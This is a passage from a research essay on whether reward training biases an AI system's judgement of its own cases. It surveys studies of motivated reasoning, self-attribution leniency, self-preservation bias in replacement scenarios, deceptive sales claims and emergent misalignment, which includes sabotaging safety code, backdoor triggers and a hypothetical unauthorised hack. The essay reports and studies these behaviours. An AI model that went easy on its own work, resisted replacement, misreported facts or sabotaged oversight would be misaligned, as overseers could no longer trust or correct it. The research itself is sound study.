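Suppose the learner has no b and must judge everybody by the same rule. The average squared error is 2(w − 1)² and the average reward is 0.01w. Training raises w until the extra error cancels the extra reward, which happens when 4(w − 1) = 0.01, or w = 1.0025. The rule drifts slightly for everyone, but the 99% of cases without a reward keep it almost accurate, as the capability-entanglement reply predicts.

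If the learner can also use b, it can raise its own scores without affecting anyone else's. When w = 1, each of its own cases adds b² to the error and b to the reward, so error minus reward is smallest at b = 0.5. The learner then scores its own cases 0.5 too high, compared with an average true value of 1. It still judges strangers' cases perfectly, so testing it on those cases would not reveal the bias.

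The share of cases that are the learner's own does not affect this result, because it multiplies the error and the reward equally. Even if the learner applied the concept to a million strangers for every case of its own, the exception would still settle at 0.5.

Corrective feedback reduces the excess. If errors on the judge's own cases count five times as much, perhaps because partners refuse unfair contracts, the balance becomes 10b = 1 and the excess falls to 0.1. A penalty for having an exception can also help. Suppose that errors count normally again, but keeping a separate rule adds 0.09b² to the quantity that training minimizes.

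| Version | w | Average excess on own cases |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everybody | 1.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Separate term for own cases | 1 | 0.5 |
| Separate term, own-case errors count five times | 1 | 0.1 |
| Separate term, exception costs 0.09b² | About 1.002 | About 0.05 |

With the added penalty, the excess does depend on the share of own cases. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, the excess would rise from about 0.05 to about 0.27, because the learner would collect the reward more often for the same penalty. A fixed penalty therefore protects best against exceptions that the learner would seldom use.

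In this model, wide use protects a concept only where exceptions are hard to learn or something corrects them. Byrnes's tofu example suggests that z would be readily available, since a competent system has to know which plans are its own. How hard it would be to learn to bend a judgement using z is a separate question that depends on how real networks learn narrow exceptions.

The model also assumes that the true value of each of the learner's own cases is available during training. If nobody could tell whether the learner's own contracts were fair, there would be no error to counteract the reward, and b would keep growing without some other penalty. On the other hand, the model has reward act directly on w and b, as it would in a language model. In a learner that worked the way Byrnes describes the brain, prediction errors alone would set both numbers, and any bias would have to come from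 how the learner chose or categorized its cases.

Human bias is also less regular than b. The learner adds 0.5 to an outrageous contract as readily as to a borderline one, whereas Kunda's participants were biased only as far as they could justify. Some of Konow's dictators extended their bias to strangers, which the learner cannot do because z is always 0 for strangers. The calculation gives only the point at which training would settle, not how long a network would take to learn the exception or whether training would end first.

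## Experiments on language models

The numerical illustration assumed that a learner could easily acquire an exception for its own cases, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks do. To be a direct precedent, an experiment would have to show that a language model judges competently when it has no stake, that it judges the same facts differently in its own case, and that reward caused the difference. Most experiments show one or two of these. Changing a model's role through its prompt takes much less compute than training it several times with different rewards, so researchers know much more about the effects of roles than of reward.

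### Training a model to prefer one answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, each with a different reward. One copy was rewarded for complying with harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank. Two others advised on choices between a safe option and a gamble, with one rewarded for recommending the safe option and the other for recommending the gamble. The last two advised on choices between a payoff now and a larger one later, with one rewarded for recommending each option. In each of ten rounds, a copy wrote 16 answers to every question, reasoning before each answer, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

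Howe and Carroll then gave the copies new questions and a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to support the answers they had learned. Under principles that favoured long-term benefit, one still recommended the immediate payoff, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year". Another reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

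To measure this, they had a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave Gemini the principles, the question and the reasoning, with instructions that listed warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the two authors also scored 50 examples from the eighth round of one setting. These scores matched Gemini's in 27 cases and differed by one point in 19. When they grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is good agreement, but it rests on one human rater and one setting. Gemini could also be misled by the reasoning it scored, and it rated the argument about not needing the money in a year as fully genuine.

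The average score rose steadily over training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the rise would vary between runs. Outside the harmful-request setting, their main prompt encouraged rationalization by asking the model for its own view of the right answer before taking it through the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more often and the trend was less smooth, but motivated reasoning usually still increased.

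The best evidence that reward was the cause comes from the copies trained in opposite directions. They saw the same kinds of questions, and each defended the answer it had been rewarded for. Training them in opposite directions serves the same purpose as randomly assigning people to be plaintiffs or defendants.

However, Howe and Carroll do not report asking the trained models to judge other parties' cases. A model with a local distortion would defend its own risky advice but notice when another adviser ignored the principles, whereas a model whose concept had drifted generally would excuse both. The rationalizations also led a small model checking the answers to approve some that it had rejected when it saw them without the reasoning. This checker was the original, untrained Llama model, so researchers could easily run the missing test by giving the trained copies the same job.

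Even then, "own case" would have an unusual meaning, because the models were advising users about the users' choices. Training had given the models a preferred answer, but they had no share of the proceeds.

### Going easy on one's own work

Researchers can compare how a language model judges its own action with how it judges the same action in a new conversation, where it has no record of having taken it. This comparison is impossible with people. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, made it with ten models. In the baseline, a user presented computer code or another action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the model gave the rating in the same reply as the action or in the next one.

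Khullar and colleagues could check ratings of code by running software tests. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, it scored a working solution above a failing one about 99% of the time. This figure fell to 89% when it rated the code in the same reply that contained it, and to 92% when it rated the code in the next reply. It became more lenient mostly toward code that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5's working solutions above its failing ones about 99% of the time in both formats.

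Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards more lenient ones.

This is strong evidence that a model can judge competently in general while its judgement of its own case is distorted. The model and the action are the same in both conditions, which rules out the innocent explanation that people know more about their own behaviour than about a stranger's, at least if the relevant facts are in the code itself.

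Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings, which typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias was strongest when the model had written the code and the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. When essays that the models had not written were presented as their own, the average change in ratings ranged from 0.74 points more lenient to 2.42 points harsher.

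A test of the negotiating system has to use the system's own plans. If designers write a contract and label it as the system's own, the system may judge it soundly and still judge a contract it has just drafted too leniently. The results also support having a separate copy judge each plan.

The experiment cannot show whether reward training caused the leniency, because each model had the same training in every condition. Reward training may have taught the models to stand by what they have said. But they also learned from text by people, who usually defend a solution they have just posted, and imitation alone could produce the same leniency. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the test on versions of one model saved before and after reward training.

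### Judging an upgrade from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models a decision that resembles the mock lawsuit. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a company was considering replacing an AI system with one that scored up to five points better on average. Each model advised the company twice using the same scores, once as the installed system and once as the replacement.

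Thirteen of the 23 models favoured whichever system they were playing, installed or replacement, in more than 40% of scenarios. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would do so in 25% of them. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Migliarini and colleagues also asked some models to give advice as an outside party. The most biased of these usually gave the same advice as an outsider and as the replacement, but often gave different advice as the installed system, so most of the distortion came from resisting replacement.

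The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better, and it generally shrank as the gap grew, as Kunda's theory predicts. Models in the installed role invented reasons to stay, such as the risk of integrating a new system, and dismissed the same reasons when playing the replacement.

One transcript suggests that the model's judgement may have been sound. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to mention stability and integration costs "to argue for retention". The prompt had given the model a role, and it may have treated advocacy as part of the job, as a lawyer would. When the researchers told one model to put the company's utility above its personal interests, its rate fell from 77% to 48%. As in Spamann's classroom, a role was enough to produce one-sided conclusions even though no reward depended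 on them.

A low rate does not prove good judgement either. In 24% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued against the system it was playing. In a separate test under its real name, it accepted replacement by nearly every competitor, including some with lower scores.

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in one small model from 86% to 42%, but Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from longer reasoning. The task may explain the difference, since the upgrade scenarios provide two lists of scores that a model can simply compare.

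Comparisons between roles can also mislead. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents had to trace a defect through a chain of companies. With six companies in the chain, GPT agents located the defect correctly 6% of the time when it came from their own company and 37% when it came from another. This apparent favouritism disappeared when the researchers compared agents at equal distances from the defect. An agent at the point where the defect entered saw it arrive in the incoming material, so it blamed the previous link.

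Language models do not always show more bias than people. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people simulated by language models played a game in pairs, and the gap between the credit they took for good outcomes and the blame they took for bad ones was smaller than in real people. The simulated people also chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, which leaves little room for any bias to show.

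### Condemning a person for a similar answer

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether models criticize others for reasoning they use themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. The models estimated who was the pilot, then revised the estimate after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Both models first assumed that the man was more likely to be the pilot, then revised their estimates roughly as probability theory requires.

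After some unrelated questions, the models read about Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On seven-point scales of fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o gave this statement a median rating of 2 and Claude a median of 1. Participants in the original 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues gave medians of 3 to 4.

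The models' own estimates weaken the charge of hypocrisy, because they imply that Person X was wrong. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the models nearly always estimated that no nurse performs surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whether man or woman.

Suppose everyone is either a doctor or a nurse, half of all doctors operate, and the chance of being a doctor is initially 70% for the man and 30% for the woman. If 1% of nurses also operate, learning about the surgery raises the chances to about 99% for the man and 96% for the woman, so Person X is right by a small margin. If no nurses operate, both chances rise to 100% and Person X is wrong. In that case, the models' answer that the statement is inaccurate would be consistent, though their answer that it is unfair may still have been too harsh.

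The models also had no stake in either task, and they never rated the fairness of their own estimates. The experiment therefore compares what a model does with how it judges someone else, as the human study of blame and electric shocks did. It doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because Vitali and Banaji tested finished models and didn't vary their training. Developers do reward models for avoiding statements that people find sexist, which might explain why the models judged so severely. Vitali and Banaji had predicted that Claude would be the harsher judge because Anthropic trains it on explicit principles. Claude was harsher, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show that this training was the cause.

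### Whether reward changes beliefs or only claims

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. In their main experiment, a shopping assistant helped customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant had private information about whether the cheapest product had that feature. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had it.

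| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

False claims rose by 64 percentage points when the assistant had no information and by 56 when it had clear information to the contrary. Clear evidence did little to prevent this increase, much as people still made excuses about charity lotteries when they knew the exact odds.

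To find out what the models believed, the researchers asked them multiple-choice questions about the feature and recorded the probability they gave each answer. After training, the models' claims were less closely tied to these probabilities. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than they had lost track of it.

This experiment comes close to meeting all three conditions. The models still seemed to judge the facts competently, they departed from them when selling, and reward had caused the change. But the distortion was mainly in what the models reported, and the proposal to read internal concepts is meant to avoid relying on reports.

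The result is only partly reassuring. The reward depended on what the assistant said to the customer, so training could increase it without changing the assistant's beliefs. The negotiating system's reward depends on the readout of its judgement, so training would put pressure on that readout. The multiple-choice test might also miss a belief that changes only during a sale, since the test is given separately, with no customer present.

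In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a similar split between moral judgement and action. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, has to record an average emergency wait of 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires a figure below 30. The model OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

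In about one in five scenarios with an incentive to act wrongly, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with one in ten without the incentive. With so few scenarios, chance could explain most of that difference, but a finer measure based on the probability of each option also showed an effect. Part of the gap between judgment and action, with or without the incentive, arose because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

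Reblitz-Richardson also compared stages of training, which most researchers had not done. The gap was already there after the model had learned to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences did not widen it, and the final stage of reinforcement learning widened it only slightly, if at all. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 also showed the gap, while a version that the research institute Ai2 built from the same underlying model did not. The training method evidently matters, but reward is not clearly the cause. In these cases the model's judgement also remained accessible and sound, so a reward could be based on it.

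A probe may also be able to detect rationalization. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Probes of internal activity could predict this before the models had written any reasoning, and did so as well as another language model that read the whole explanation. However, the models were responding to a hint rather than a reward, and the experiment put no pressure on them to evade the probes.

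Motivated reasoning would be harder to identify outside controlled experiments. Suppose developers test a model's hacking skills and tell it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model finds evidence that its surroundings are real, discounts the evidence and breaks into an outside company's computers.

If a model rejected evidence against its instructions when accepting it would have meant stopping its task, that would look like motivated reasoning. But a model that believed its instructions would also have an honest reason to distrust the evidence, just as people with different prior beliefs can honestly disagree about a study. The case would be only suggestive unless researchers also varied the reward or showed the same evidence to a model that had no task to finish.

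### Changing the reward for accurate blame

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) came closer to testing how reward affects a model's judgement of its own actions. The researchers first showed models 200 ambiguous failures, such as a program that might have timed out because of bad code or a slow server. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Most models changed their verdict in over 20% of cases, usually blaming circumstances when judging as the agent and blaming the agent when judging as the reviewer.

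Li and colleagues then trained a small model on financial questions and database queries for which they knew the cause of each failure. They classed a failure as external if the model had lacked necessary information, and as the model's own if it had the information and still answered wrongly. They trained the model first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using the right format, identifying the cause of failures accurately and answering correctly. They also repeated the training without some of these rewards.

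The table shows how often the model blamed circumstances as the agent responsible and the agent as a reviewer, for the same failure.

| Training | Financial questions | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with all rewards | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Without the reward for accurate blame | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Without the reward for correct answers | 15.9% | 22.8% |

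The third row seems to support the argument from human bias. Rewarding good results without rewarding accurate blame left the model more biased than it was before reinforcement learning. The fourth row makes this harder to believe, because the bias rose almost as much when the model was still rewarded for accurate blame. Corrective feedback on the judgement was not enough alone, and self-interest does not explain why both rewards were needed. Li and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs, so some of the differences may be noise.

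The researchers did not reward the model for excusing itself. In this part of the study, they also prompted it to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of the bias came from following those instructions.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, came closer to the alignment proposal by rewarding a model according to its own evaluations. The model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels, compared the arguments in pairs, and earned reward for the ones it judged better. Its verdicts became more decisive and depended less on the order of the options. But it remained prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to changing its verdict when someone reframed a question. It also adopted the style it rewarded. Training could similarly make a fairness readout steadier without making it a better measure of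 fairness.

The table compares the main experiments by the three conditions.

| Study | Competent judgement without a stake | Distorted own-case judgement | Reward as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and Carroll | Not tested after training | Biased reasoning, but no comparison with other parties' cases | Yes |
| Khullar and colleagues | Yes, checked with software tests | Yes | Not tested |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Partly, from advice given as an outsider | Yes, though some may be advocacy | Not tested |
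| Vitali and Banaji | Yes, on the probability task | Not tested | Not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, in multiple-choice answers | Mainly in claims | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Partly; the best version assigned blame correctly 61–71% of the time | Yes, with instructed roles | Partly; no reward for excuses |

Combining two of these designs would fill most of the gap. Researchers could reward some copies of a model for rating their own code highly, reward others for rating it accurately, and then have every copy rate both its own code and code from another source.

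### Whether narrow training stays narrow

Other research shows how far the effects of narrow training tend to spread. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The resulting model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

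Betley's model learned by imitation, but reward can have a similar effect. In another 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. Once the model had learned to cheat for reward, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research.

Language models seem to learn a narrow change in behaviour less easily than a general one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Training it only on bad medical advice made it misbehave on other subjects too. They got the narrow version only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted towards general misbehaviour. The general version also fitted the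 training examples better for a given amount of change to the network. One plausible reason is that the network already represents something like a malicious character, and strengthening that character takes less change than strengthening it and also learning when to switch it off.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that when a model already represented two sets of prompts similarly, training changed its internal activity on both in more similar ways. If this holds for fairness, a bias towards "our 70–30 split" should spread readily to "their 70–30 split", because the two have much in common.

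How far the effects of narrow training spread is still uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but says its cause "remains contested". It also cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

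*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

These experiments also measure models' behavior more than their concepts. A model that writes insecure code and praises tyranny may still classify both as harmful. The security-class control even suggests that the model understood harm correctly, because the effects of training depended on whether the code would deceive anyone. So the experiments show that narrow training can have general effects on behavior, but not that it distorts an evaluative concept everywhere.

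### When a change stays local

If a distorted concept spread as readily as misconduct, reward pressure on the negotiating system's own plans would tend to shift the concept generally, and tests on strangers' disputes could reveal the shift. The closest human precedent would then be the dictators in Konow's experiment who carried their bias over to strangers.

But Betley and colleagues also found that they could confine the misbehaviour by including examples of secure code in the training. They trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and secure code when it did not. The model misbehaved widely when the phrase was present and seemed normal when it was absent.

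Training would penalize the negotiating system's wrong forecasts about strangers' disputes, so the system would have many ordinary examples of this kind. Those examples might teach it to limit the distortion to its own plans, if it can recognize those plans as easily as Betley's model recognized the phrase.

Training prompts can limit the spread too. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leave the request out when they use the model. For example, each training example that contains insecure code might begin with a request for it. Training then puts less pressure on the model to become generally malicious, because the insecure code follows the user's request. In Anthropic's study, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in the training environment greatly reduced its other misbehaviour, although it continued to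 cheat there.

Such a prompt might protect the negotiating system's judgement of strangers' contracts, but not necessarily its judgement of its own contracts, since it could still learn to overrate any plan that appeared in a setting like the one used in training. The designers would then have less general drift, but they would also no longer see the errors on strangers' contracts that could have alerted them to the local distortion.
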